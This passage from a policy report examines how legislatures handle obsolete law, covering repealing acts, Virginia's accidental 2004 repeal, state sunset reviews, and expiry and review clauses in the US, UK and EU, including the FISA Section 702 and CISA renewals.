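However, the two rates measure different kinds of work. The latest statute, the Repealing and Amending Act 2025, repealed 71 Acts. PRS Legislative Research's *The Repealing and Amending Bill, 2025* (2025) notes that 65 of them were amending Acts, which only changed the wording of other laws. Those laws already contained the new wording, so repealing the amending Acts changed nothing. The other six included an 1886 tramways law and a 1976 law about a fund for equalising sugar prices. If earlier batches had a similar mix, most of the 1,577 repeals were tidying that took little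 research.

The speed fits that description. The government introduced the bill on 15 December, and SCC Online's *Comprehensive Overview of the Repealing and Amending Act, 2025* (2025) gives 20 December as the date it took effect. But the Act also changed a rule still in use, by ending the need for a court to validate certain wills. A critic quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Parliament passes bill to repeal, amend 71 laws* objected that the government had treated the bill as a technical formality without assessing its effects on people. The objection seems fair about the wills, though weak about the amending Acts. Bills seen as housekeeping get little scrutiny, so they are a bad place for substantive changes.

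### An accidental repeal in Virginia

In 2004 Virginia's legislature set out to remove its "blue laws", old bans on Sunday trading that the state no longer enforced. Virginia also had a little-known day-of-rest law, which entitled every worker to 24 consecutive hours off each week and let non-managers choose Sunday, or Saturday if they observed the Sabbath then. Exempt businesses could refuse. The labour code created this exemption, but the list of exempt businesses was in the Sunday trading law (Kaufman & Canoles, *Richmond Judge Enjoins Changes to Virginia’s Day of Rest Laws*, 2004). Over the years the list had grown to cover most employment in the state.

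The clean-up bill repealed both the list and the section that relied on it, but left the workers' entitlement in place. swvalaw's *Exemptions from day of rest law wiped out by mistake* (2004), a post on a local law blog, gives the two section numbers. As a result, hospitals, factories and shops had to give staff a weekend day off on request or face fines and triple pay. "No one noticed" when the bill passed, according to CBS News' *Resting On The Sabbath In Va*. A reader checking whether each repealed section was obsolete could easily have missed the problem, because the harm came from a different law that the bill did not change.

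Newspapers noticed the mistake in the last days of June, just before the change took effect on 1 July. Workers began telling their managers that they would take Sundays off. Retailers and other large employers, including Kmart and the hospital company HCA, pressed Governor Mark Warner for a special session, according to Progressive Grocer's *Retailers Urge Repeal of Virginia Sundays-Off Law* (2004). On 2 July a Richmond court blocked enforcement for 90 days. The governor recalled all 140 lawmakers, who restored the exemptions on 13 July, according to Kaufman & Canoles' *Employment Law Update* (2004). The mistake was law for twelve days and enforceable for about one. Virginia corrected it strikingly quickly, whereas the American email rule has outlasted several reform bills. The difference is probably that the error gave thousands of employers an immediate and expensive problem, and nobody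 organised to defend it.

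## Sunset clauses and their measured effects

A sunset clause sets an expiry date when the legislature passes a law or creates an agency, so it is clear from the start what will expire without renewal, and when. Britain's government, by contrast, set a deadline for thousands of existing laws and then had to work out what they were. In the American states, the period before a sunset clause takes effect is typically between four and twelve years, and the legislature usually also requires a review before then.

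Congress put an end date in the Alien and Sedition Acts of 1798, which expired with John Adams's presidency. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, do not count this as a modern sunset clause because nobody intended to renew the Acts. Colorado adopted the first modern sunset law in 1976. By 2014 all states except Iowa, Massachusetts and North Dakota had adopted one, and five had repealed theirs. Congress uses sunset clauses selectively, for example in the tax cuts of George W. Bush's first term and parts of the Patriot Act.

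The early reformers hoped that regular reviews would weed out obsolete and wasteful programmes. The economist Ryan Quandt writes for the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, that enthusiasm had faded by the 1990s and several states had switched to performance audits, which carry no threat of expiry.

### How a sunset review works

Legislative staff or state auditors usually do the review. They first collect data and look briefly at the agency, then examine its operations and performance in full. They interview board members, staff and people in the profession, attend meetings, and read minutes, financial audits, complaints and licensing data. They send a report to the legislature, where several committees may consider it. A single review can take from several hundred to several thousand hours.

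A legislature can renew an expiring law or agency with or without changes, merge it into another body, or let it lapse. Maryland's State Board of Electrologists licensed people who remove hair with an electric current. A 2002 review concluded that the state should keep regulating electrolysis but that too few licensees remained to support a separate board. The state abolished the board and gave its work to a committee under the State Board of Nursing. Counts of abolished boards can therefore overstate how much law has been removed, because a board's rules may stay in force after it is abolished.

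States differ in what they review. In 2010 ten states used comprehensive review, in which every agency created by statute is reviewed on a fixed schedule. Eight used regulatory review, which covers only licensing and regulatory boards. Twelve, including Texas, used selective review of particular agencies and boards, and six used discretionary review, in which the legislature chooses what to examine. Some states combined two types. Ten states also let legislators attach an expiry date to a particular law, which is how Congress normally uses sunset clauses.

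Most state reviews assess whether an agency is worth keeping. They are less suited to finding obsolete provisions, since an agency can perform well while one of its rules refers to equipment nobody makes any more. Quandt distinguishes these agency-based sunsets from rule-based ones, which put the regulations themselves up for renewal. He and his co-author count only four states that adopted the rule-based kind.

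### How often a review ends anything

Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 reviews in eleven states. The legislatures ended 104 of the boards and laws, or 21%.

| State | Type of review | Years | Reviews | Ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Comprehensive | 2005–2010 | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | Selective | 2006–2013 | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | Regulatory | 2007–2012 | 47 | 3 | 6% |
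| Nevada | Comprehensive | 2012 | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Oklahoma | Discretionary | 2012 | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Alaska | Comprehensive | 2012–2014 | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| Connecticut | Selective | 2013–2014 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Delaware | Comprehensive | 2014 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Arizona | Comprehensive | 2007–2013 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Washington | Discretionary | 2007–2014 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Hawaii | Regulatory | 2010–2014 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
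| Total | | | 505 | 104 | 21% |

Ohio accounts for more than half of the reviews and three quarters of the terminations, because it reviews far more small boards and ad hoc committees than other states do. Without Ohio, the share of reviews that end in termination falls to about 11%, and without Texas as well it falls to 7%. The type of review explains little of the difference between states. Ohio, Alaska, Delaware and Arizona all used comprehensive review, but only Ohio terminated any of the bodies it reviewed.

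Sunset reviews seem to lead to changes more often than terminations. In a sample of fifteen reviews, which Baugus and Bose call nonscientific, legislatures renewed seven boards or laws with significant changes or recommendations, renewed five without, abolished two and put off a decision on one. A rule that is still in use but no longer fits its technology usually needs amending rather than repealing. However, many changes that follow a sunset review concern a board's membership, funding or duties.

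A low termination rate could mean either that most boards are useful or that legislators are lenient, and nobody has an independent count of how many boards deserved to end.

### Savings in Texas, and none in the averages

Baugus and Bose call the official case for sunset reviews the "good government theory." Under this theory, reviews let legislators end agencies and laws that have outlived their usefulness and trim those that have become bloated. The theory is difficult to test because nobody can observe what the same state would have spent without reviews.

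A 2013 report by a Nevada legislative subcommittee tried to estimate the savings from the sunset process in other states using fiscal notes, which are official estimates of what a bill will cost or save. By this method, Texas saved about $783.7 million over the 27 years to 2009 and spent about $28.6 million on reviews, a return of $27 for every dollar. Minnesota's return was $42. But fiscal notes are forecasts, and the method counts every saving in a sunset bill as a result of the sunset process, including savings from changes that legislators might have made anyway.

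In a 2009 doctoral dissertation at Clemson University, Jonathan Waller compared government spending per person in states with and without sunset laws. States with sunset laws spent slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Among the types of review, states with regulatory review spent the most on average and states with discretionary review the least, but these differences were also small and not significant.

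Baugus and Bose suggest that both findings could be right if inefficient states were more likely to adopt sunset laws, and reviews then brought their spending down to the level of other states. A simpler explanation is that the savings were too small to detect in a comparison of whole state budgets. Texas's claimed total works out at about $29 million a year, and the state's annual budget had passed $80 billion by 2009. The Texas reviews may well have saved many times what they cost without visibly changing what taxpayers owed.

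### Why legislatures keep the reviews

If reviews end few agencies and save little, legislators may have other reasons for holding them. The political advantage theory is that sunset reviews are mostly for show and let incumbents claim to be holding government to account. Baugus and Bose cannot rule this out but doubt it, because candidates campaign on taxes, schools and crime, and few voters know what a licensing board does.

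Baugus and Bose initially suspected that legislators threaten to terminate boards in order to extract donations and support from the people who benefit from them, but found only weak signs of this. Among 25 states with usable information, five gave the decision to a committee more partisan than the legislature as a whole, four involved the legislature's leaders, and one did both. These measures are indirect, and a proper test would look at donations in the months before each review. Such a test seems worth running, since McKinley argues that a statute's beneficiaries defend it energetically.

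One explanation for sunset clauses is that they give legislators bargaining power. Once a legislature has created an agency, the governor runs it, and the agency tends to drift towards the governor's preferences. Most state legislators are part-time, and their main means of control is the budget. But an agency usually sits inside a large department, and cutting off the whole department's money is too extreme to be a believable threat. A sunset clause lets legislators threaten the agency alone, since the agency ends if they do nothing. Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, said that even "the lowliest legislator" could have an impact when an agency faced its sunset date. Texas once let the board that licensed its dentists expire after the board failed to work out a compromise that legislators wanted.

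This account explains why legislatures might value reviews that end few boards. It also means that legislators decide how to use the threat of expiry. An agency facing expiry will modernise its rules if the legislature asks, but it will just as readily accept an unrelated demand. Another Texas senator, Gonzalo Barrientos, gave much of the credit to the professional staff, who did detailed work that one or two members could not do alone. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the review itself, and would remain without the threat.

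### Effects on regulation and on the passage of bills

Sobel and Dove (2016), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, compared the states' procedures for reviewing regulations and found less regulation in states with sunset provisions. This is more direct evidence than Waller's because it concerns the rules themselves. But in a comparison between states, the effect of a sunset provision is hard to separate from the politics behind it, because a state whose voters dislike regulation is more likely both to adopt one and to regulate lightly. The quantity of regulation is also a poor measure of obsolescence, because a legislature could cut many rules and leave the outdated ones in force.

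Sunset clauses may also lead legislatures to pass laws that would otherwise fail. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking*, found that including a sunset clause made bills in the 2007–2008 Congress more likely to pass. Opponents have less reason to fight a law that will come up again in a few years. If legislators then renew these laws out of habit, the clauses leave more laws to review later. Twelve states try to prevent this through "sunrise" reviews, which require anyone who wants a new regulatory board to justify it first, usually with a cost-benefit analysis. Baugus and Bose say that researchers have not yet established whether these reviews deter unnecessary boards.

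### An implausibly large effect on income

*An Iridescent Sunset*, a 2025 article by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*, makes the most striking claim for sunset laws. It uses data for 1963 to 2022 to compare states that adopted sunset laws with states that did not. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that adoption is associated with a rise in real GDP per person of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. The gains taper off about five years after adoption.

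An increase of 27% over a decade requires about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year. American GDP per person has historically grown by about 2% a year, so an adopting state would have had to more than double its normal growth rate. Few economic policies have effects that large, and the reviews look much too small to produce one. Texas's claimed savings over 27 years total about $40 per resident, and many of the bodies that states review are small licensing boards, like the one for Maryland's electrologists. Reviews could in principle raise income by removing barriers to work and business, which state budgets would not record. But that effect would need to be enormous and come from changing only a small part of each state's law.

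In the study's own checks, excluding states without a good match for comparison made the average effect meaningfully smaller, and Quandt concludes that a subset of states drives the largest estimates. Some groups of adopting states had small or even negative effects. He also says the evidence is strongest over the short to medium term.

The oil boom, or another event that affected a few adopting states at about the right time, could also produce this pattern. Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas all adopted sunset laws in the late 1970s, when oil prices were rising steeply and Alaska's pipeline had just opened. Prices began to fall a few years later, which would look like the gains from sunset reviews tapering off. This is a conjecture, but an analysis that found a large effect in such states would need to rule it out before crediting the reviews.

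Jones's and Quandt's employers are also a reason for some caution. Jones works for Vulcan Technologies, which sells AI tools for reviewing regulations, and a finding that reviewing rules makes states much richer would help sell them. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, a policy group. Their jobs do not show that the numbers are wrong, and Quandt is open about the weak points. The size of the estimate would be a problem even if someone else had produced it.

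Quandt's explanation of the timing is more believable than the total. He thinks the first round of reviews clears a backlog of agencies that were barely worth having, after which agencies learn how to survive and the process becomes routine. Baugus and Bose similarly suggest that returns fall once the early reviews have dealt with the worst problems. They cite a Texas senator, twice a member of the state's sunset commission, who wanted to abolish it because it had outlived its usefulness. Jones and Quandt have much less evidence on rule-based sunsets, the kind closest to the problem of obsolete regulation. Tennessee stands out with an estimated gain of roughly $3,000 per person, but it is difficult to separate the effect of sunset rules in one state from everything else that happened there.

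### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

State reviews mostly concern boards, so they offer little evidence on whether an expiry date helps keep a technology law current. Three federal laws provide a better test, and their outcomes differed greatly.

Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act in 1998, when few households had internet access. For three years, the act barred states and local governments from imposing new taxes on internet access, or taxes that singled out online trade, while a commission studied the subject. Congress renewed the ban in 2001, 2004 and 2007, twice after letting it lapse.

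Two of the renewals updated the law. The 1998 definition of internet access left out telecommunications services, which made sense when people dialled up over an ordinary phone line. When broadband arrived over both phone lines and television cables, some states taxed the phone version as telecommunications while the cable version went untaxed. The 2004 renewal extended the tax ban to telecommunications services used to provide internet access. The 2007 renewal rewrote the definition again and mentioned email and instant messaging. Congress would probably have taken longer to make these changes if the law had been permanent from the start, because broadband companies would have had to persuade Congress to take up a separate bill.

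That renewal lasted until 2014. After several short extensions, Congress made the ban permanent in 2016. The permanent ban gave companies and states certainty and removed the expiration date that had twice led Congress to reconsider the definition.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or with each other. Congress set it to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown. Companies had no protection for new sharing until Congress renewed the Act on 12 November. That renewal lasted until 30 January 2026, and the Act then lapsed again for several days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026).

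In February Congress extended the Act to the end of September and made the extension retroactive to the original expiry date (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). Retroactive protection helps companies that risked sharing information during a lapse, but it cannot recover the warnings that cautious companies withheld. Another stopgap then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

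None of this has updated the Act. The February extension left its substance unchanged, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, told Roll Call for *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he thought the statute would "absolutely" benefit from new ones, such as a definition of distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He wanted Congress to renew the current text for a medium term first, to give legislators time to write the changes.

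Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the law itself. A House committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a bill to renew it until 2035 with some changes, and Senator Gary Peters has two bipartisan bills to extend it for the same period. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked every long-term renewal. He wants Congress to adopt an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

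The email bill of 2016 died because an unrelated surveillance amendment left its sponsors preferring no bill. Paul's demand is similar, but here the old law expires if nothing passes. An expiry date gives more leverage to anyone who can block a renewal, since the law's supporters cannot simply wait. The short extensions have reduced the damage, and Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in how companies share information. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share. In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to attach a renewal until 2035 to the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

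### Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

Section 702 let American intelligence agencies require communications companies in the United States to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the procedures for up to a year at a time. The agencies also received messages between their targets and Americans, and the FBI could search those messages by an American's name or email address without a warrant.

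The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required an individual order for each target, and by 2007 the government was complaining that getting these orders took too many resources when it wanted foreigners' messages from American companies. Congress passed a stopgap that expired after about six months, then added section 702 to the Act in July 2008 with its own expiry date. Every renewal set a new date, and Congress has generally amended the law when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

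Congress's early 2018 renewal required the attorney general to adopt search procedures consistent with the Constitution, and limited the FBI's searches. The 2024 renewal went much further, making 56 changes by its supporters' count, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026). It barred the agencies from collecting messages that merely mention a target, and required the FBI's deputy director to approve searches for politicians and journalists. It also let the agencies seek information about international trade in drugs such as synthetic opioids.

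One of the 2024 changes updated the law for new technology. Congress had defined the companies that must cooperate as telecommunications carriers, providers of communication or remote computing services, and others with access to the messages themselves. It then added any service provider with access to equipment that may transmit or store communications. Data centres were reportedly the target, though the government has never formally disclosed this. Critics feared that the definition would reach coffee shops and landlords. The text exempts food service establishments, hotels and homes, but it could still cover the landlord of an office building. The Biden administration promised to use the power only for the kind of business that had prompted the change, but the Trump administration has made no such promise. Senator Mark Warner's attempt to clarify the wording never became law.

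Bennett Moses illustrates this drafting problem with car brakes. A definition that named data centres might have become obsolete within a few years, while one broad enough to last covers businesses that few legislators had in mind. A sunset clause should make the narrow definition safer, because Congress can correct it at the next renewal. Congress chose the broad definition even though the new expiry date was only two years away.

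The expiry date also gave Congress a reason to ask whether its earlier changes had worked, but legislators could not get a clear answer. By the government's count, searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Much of the fall came before the 2024 law. The FBI had also left out searches its staff made with a filtering tool, and the surveillance court reportedly ruled that these count as searches when staff are looking for information on Americans. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, told CyberScoop that "I don't think we know" what good the changes did. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, thought their effect had been dramatic. Periodic renewal is a poor test of a law if the agencies that use the law also control the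 evidence about it.

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The Trump administration wanted a further 180 days without changes, but Congress extended it by ten days and later to 12 June. Many members wanted a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. In early June a procedural vote to extend the section failed in the Senate when seven Republicans joined Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June a short extension failed in the House by 198 votes to 218, short of the two thirds it needed (DeCamp, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026). The section expired the next day.

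Collection continued anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the 2008 law has a savings provision that keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved a new one-year order in March. The provision also preserves the companies' protection from lawsuits. On a similar question in 2008, the court held that it could still enforce a demand made under the expired stopgap. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally have to follow the procedure it complained about in 2007, which requires an order for each target and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

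Section 702 therefore has a much softer deadline than the cybersecurity law. The government estimates that over 60% of the president's daily briefing depends on this collection (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*), so a sudden stop could have been serious. But the savings provision relieved the pressure on legislators, who could let the date pass in June knowing that collection could continue for nine months.

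In early December 2026 Congress had still not restored FISA Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds wants to add it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January, Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to this route, and *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026) explains why. The foundation and more than 25 other civil society groups sent a letter arguing that the renewal needs a proper debate and its own vote, and asking for a warrant requirement.

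Both sides expect the result to depend on when Congress votes. Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports section 702 and is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, said that a renewal early next year would produce "a very different 702". Supporters of the current text therefore want a vote before January, while those who want a warrant requirement have good reason to wait.

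## Review clauses that do not end the law

A review clause also puts a date in a law, but it requires someone to examine how the law is working and report by then. The law stays in force whatever they find, and if they recommend repeal, a legislature or agency still has to carry it out. Because the law doesn't expire, nobody loses legal protection when legislators run out of time, as companies did when the American cybersecurity law lapsed in 2025. But officials can ignore the clause, and the law then continues unreviewed.

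The table compares four review schemes.

| Scheme | Who reviews | Deadline | Who receives the result | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regulations, section 610 | The agency that made the rule | Ten years | The public | The agency decides whether to keep, amend or rescind the rule |
| UK regulations, 2015 Act | The responsible department | Usually five years | The public | Nothing |
| UK Acts, 2008 agreement | The responsible department | Three to five years | A House of Commons committee | Nothing, unless the committee holds an inquiry |
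| EU laws with a review clause | Usually the European Commission | Varies by law | The European Parliament and the Council | Nothing |

The questions reviewers must answer are quite well suited to finding obsolete laws. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, which independently checks the government's analysis of its regulations, lists them in *Defra improves performance on Post Implementation Reviews, but other departments lag behind* (2025). They include whether the regulation met its objectives, whether the case for it still holds, and whether something other than regulation would now work better. Section 610 requires American agencies to consider how much technology has changed in the area a rule affects. Anyone who asked these questions about the 180-day email rule would have seen the problem at once.

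### Ten-year reviews in the United States

Section 610 is part of the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which Congress passed in 1980 out of concern for small businesses, local governments and non-profit organisations. It covers only rules with a significant economic impact on a substantial number of these small entities. Each year, agencies must publish a list of the rules they are about to review, so that people can comment.

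The agency decides whether a rule has that impact. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2006) that this decision has a "domino effect" on later duties, including the periodic review. In a sample of rules from the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, agencies certified that 73% would not have a significant impact, according to GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2025). Rules certified this way are normally never reviewed under section 610.

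Agencies have also handled the yearly lists badly. GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (1999) examined the 1998 notices, most of which came from the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency. Many announced the results of reviews the agency had already finished, too late for anyone to comment. GAO had recommended that the office compiling the notices make sure they met the Act's requirements, but it later closed that recommendation as not implemented because some agencies disagreed with GAO's reading of the Act and the office did not check each entry.

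The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* concluded that agencies were unlikely to do many more section 610 reviews without tracking, oversight and meaningful enforcement. But agencies do review rules for other reasons. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) studied nine agencies that issued almost 60% of final regulations between 2001 and 2006, and found that they completed more than 1,300 reviews in that time. Reviews that agencies chose to do led to further action more often than reviews required by a statute or order, probably because agencies tend to choose rules they already suspect are not working, while a compulsory schedule also includes rules that nobody complains about. Compulsory reviews may still be worth doing, since forgotten rules attract few complaints, but few are likely to lead to changes.

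### Overdue reviews of British regulations

Britain's National Audit Office sampled regulations from 2005 and found that, four years later, departments had fully reviewed only 29% of them and had not evaluated 46% at all, according to UK Parliament's *What happened next?*. Under section 28 of the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015, ministers who regulate business or voluntary bodies must either provide for a review or publish a statement that a review would be inappropriate.

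Many departments did not comply. In 2021 they were finishing only 40% of reviews on time (Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation*, 2025). A House of Lords committee found in 2022 that nearly half of the regulations that legally required a review had not received one, and blamed the lack of a central authority to enforce the duty (UK Parliament's *Why the Government's impact assessment system is failing Parliament and the public*). The environmental watchdog for England examined 56 reviews that the environment department was required to carry out. Seven were not yet due, and the other 49 were late or missing (Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*).

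In April 2025 the Regulatory Policy Committee tried to embarrass departments by publishing a league table of 85 overdue reviews, and it obtained promises from eight of them. By December the total had fallen to 47. The committee's *Post-implementation reviews* (2025) shows that the transport department had cut its backlog from 36 to 9 and the environment department from 10 to 1. Those two cuts account for nearly all of the net fall.

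Progress has been slower since. In *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, the committee's chair, Gibson (2026), counted 40 overdue reviews in November 2026. The transport department had completed seven of its nine overdue reviews, but four more had become overdue. The housing ministry had promised to clear its six by November and still had six overdue. Publicity evidently helped to clear old reviews, but it has not made departments do new ones on time, even though they receive a reminder twelve months before each deadline.

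### Post-legislative scrutiny of British Acts

Reviews of Acts of Parliament are based on an agreement rather than a statute. In 2004 a House of Lords committee proposed that most Acts should be reviewed within six years of passing. The Law Commission also recommended reviewing Acts more systematically, and in 2008 the government agreed that departments would report on suitable Acts three to five years after they became law. The department sends a memorandum to the House of Commons committee that oversees it, and the committee decides whether to hold an inquiry. If the committee publishes a report, the government should reply within two months. The government rejected the idea of a separate committee for these reviews.

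Caygill (2021), in *Post-legislative scrutiny in the UK Parliament*, counted 91 memoranda between 2008 and 2019. Departments had reported on only 11 of the 102 Acts passed between 2010 and 2014, although all of them were old enough for review. The two Houses held 23 inquiries in the same period. The Home Office published 18 memoranda, but the Commons committee that oversees it held one inquiry.

Memoranda peaked in 2012. *Making the Law Count* (Caygill, 2023) suggests this was because a new government in the early 2010s was reviewing its opponents' laws, which it had no reason to defend. It also suggests that departments lost enthusiasm when the government's own Acts came due for review, and that Brexit and the pandemic then took up their time. The inquiries follow the same pattern, since 20 of the 23 laws they examined were passed under Labour governments. Caygill expected no memoranda in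 2023.

Nobody in government seems to keep an accurate count of reviews. Ministers told the House of Lords in 2023 that departments had published two in 2010–15 and nine in 2016–20 (Parallel Parliament), but Caygill's total is several times higher. According to an earlier answer, there was no central record (Parallel Parliament).

The inquiries that did take place produced 573 recommendations, and the government accepted 40% of them, at least in part, within two or three months. This acceptance rate makes the process look more effective than it was, because only 85 recommendations asked for legislative action and about 40% of the total required little or no government action. Caygill (2019), in *Legislation under review*, found that the government was more likely to reject recommendations that called for stronger action.

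The deadline may also be too early. A Commons committee examined the Licensing Act 2003 in the 2008–09 session and concluded that it could not yet judge the Act's full effect. Parliamentary clerks told Caygill that seven or eight years would be better for some laws. But even after eight years, a single review would do little to catch slow obsolescence, because it would come long before a rule like the email limit had visibly failed.

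### European Union review clauses

EU legislators use review clauses far more freely. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) looked at 34 laws adopted between 2014 and 2016 in the fields of four Commission departments, and found a review clause in 32 of them. Only two thirds of the Commission's proposals in the sample contained one, so Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must have added some of the clauses. Promising to review a law in a few years is an easy way to settle a disagreement about it. The AI Act of 2024 also has a review clause.

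The European Commission usually has to do the review. Of 85 reviews with a legal deadline, it delivered 69 late, by just over a year on average, and it rarely explained the delay to the legislators. Member states caused some of the delay by applying the laws late or sending in their reports late. The clauses were also often vague. One law required an evaluation after three years and another required a report on implementation after ten, but legislators had no agreed definition of either. The European Parliament's research service now keeps a running list of reviews due, most recently in Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke (2024), *Review clauses in EU legislation*.

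Besides the delays, few reports drew a prompt reaction from Parliament or the Council. Within six months of publication, Parliament had reacted to only 17 of 77 and the Council to 27, although nearly all the reports set out clear next steps. The auditors add that legislators may use a report later or in another setting. The Commission also has to follow up its own reviews, because in most fields only it can propose a new EU law.

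A review's findings are sometimes left out of the next law. In November 2013 a European Commission review of the rules for approving cars acknowledged that the laboratory emissions test might not represent real driving, so cars could pollute more on the road than the legal limits allowed. Two months later, the Commission's analysis for a new law on vehicle emissions took no account of this finding. In September 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that recognised the laboratory test and cut emissions only during it. The review had identified a test that no longer measured what legislators cared about, but it had not detected the cheating, and acting on it might not have exposed Volkswagen any sooner.

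### Why so few reviews lead to change

The people who review a rule are often the people responsible for it. Dudley and Ellig (2024), in *Regulatory Reform*, point out that American agencies have a strong incentive to analyse a new rule, because a White House office can hold it up if they don't. If they fail to analyse an old rule, it stays in place. Companies may not press for a review either, since those that have already paid to comply gain less from the rule's repeal.

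Many reviews also lack evidence. To judge whether a rule works, a reviewer needs to know what would have happened without it, which is hard to reconstruct years later. Nine of the 34 EU laws did not require member states to collect any data, and two thirds of the completed EU reviews reported gaps in their evidence. British reviewers often use whatever evidence is available and may know little about how the regulation works in practice, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Is regulation working as intended?* (2021). The committee's *From review to reform* says that too often "nothing changes" even when reviewers find that a regulation is working badly.

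Good data and outside reviewers seem to help reviews succeed. America's road safety agency publishes a schedule of reviews and can draw on regular accident statistics. Its estimates of what its rules achieve appear more accurate than other agencies'. Dudley and Ellig's best example of review leading to reform is the removal, beginning in the 1970s, of American price controls on airlines, railways and trucking. Economists could compare regulated fares on flights between states with the markedly lower unregulated fares on flights within a state. Academics did much of this research, and politicians of both parties took it up. Congress eventually abolished the agency that had set the fares.

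An expiry date can also push legislators to act on a review. In 2014 Britain's Parliament rushed through an act on storing records of people's phone and internet use. The act was due to expire at the end of 2016, and it required an independent reviewer, the barrister David Anderson, to examine surveillance law as a whole. Anderson recommended replacing the existing laws with a single new one, and Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act a month before the deadline.

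### Making survival depend on a review

The US Department of Health and Human Services tried to apply this combination to almost all of its regulations at once. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of Donald Trump's first term, it published a rule under which a regulation would expire ten years after its issue unless the department had assessed whether section 610 applied to it. If the section did apply, the department would also have to complete the review. It would have five years to do this for older regulations, up from two in the original proposal. Officials argued that agencies had neglected section 610 for decades because neglecting it had no consequences.

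Critics objected that the reviews would be too much work for a department in the middle of a pandemic. Its regulations cover food, medicines and health insurance for the elderly, and it could have accidentally let one expire that hospitals or patients relied on. The British retained EU law bill later ran into the same difficulty. A more serious objection was that a government could abolish rules by choosing not to review them. To repeal a regulation, an American agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that a court can examine. The department replied, in effect, that it had already taken comments when it attached the expiry dates. But those comments concerned thousands of regulations together, and could hardly have dealt with the merits of each.

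Santa Clara County in California and several health and advocacy groups sued over the rule in March 2021. The Biden administration postponed it and then withdrew it in May 2022, before it took effect, so there is no evidence on how many regulations would have lapsed.

Manns (2025) proposes a milder version in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*. Each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, would regularly compare the actual costs and benefits of the agency's economically significant regulations, usually those with an annual effect of $100 million or more. If a regulation's costs exceeded its benefits, the agency would have to rescind it, modify it, or justify it again with a new analysis. A useful rule would not lapse just because nobody had reviewed it.

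Manns's plan addresses two weaknesses of ordinary reviews, because the agency would not judge its own rule and would have to respond to the result. Manns considers giving the job to GAO, the White House office that checks new rules, or a new agency, but prefers inspectors general because they already oversee their agencies. Their independence is less secure than it appears, though, since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. The plan would also depend on good data, and Manns suggests a pilot study before any wider use. It would miss most of the rules that Japan's officials were looking for, because a requirement to file on a floppy disk rarely costs close to $100 million a year.

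## How courts update old statutes, and where they refuse

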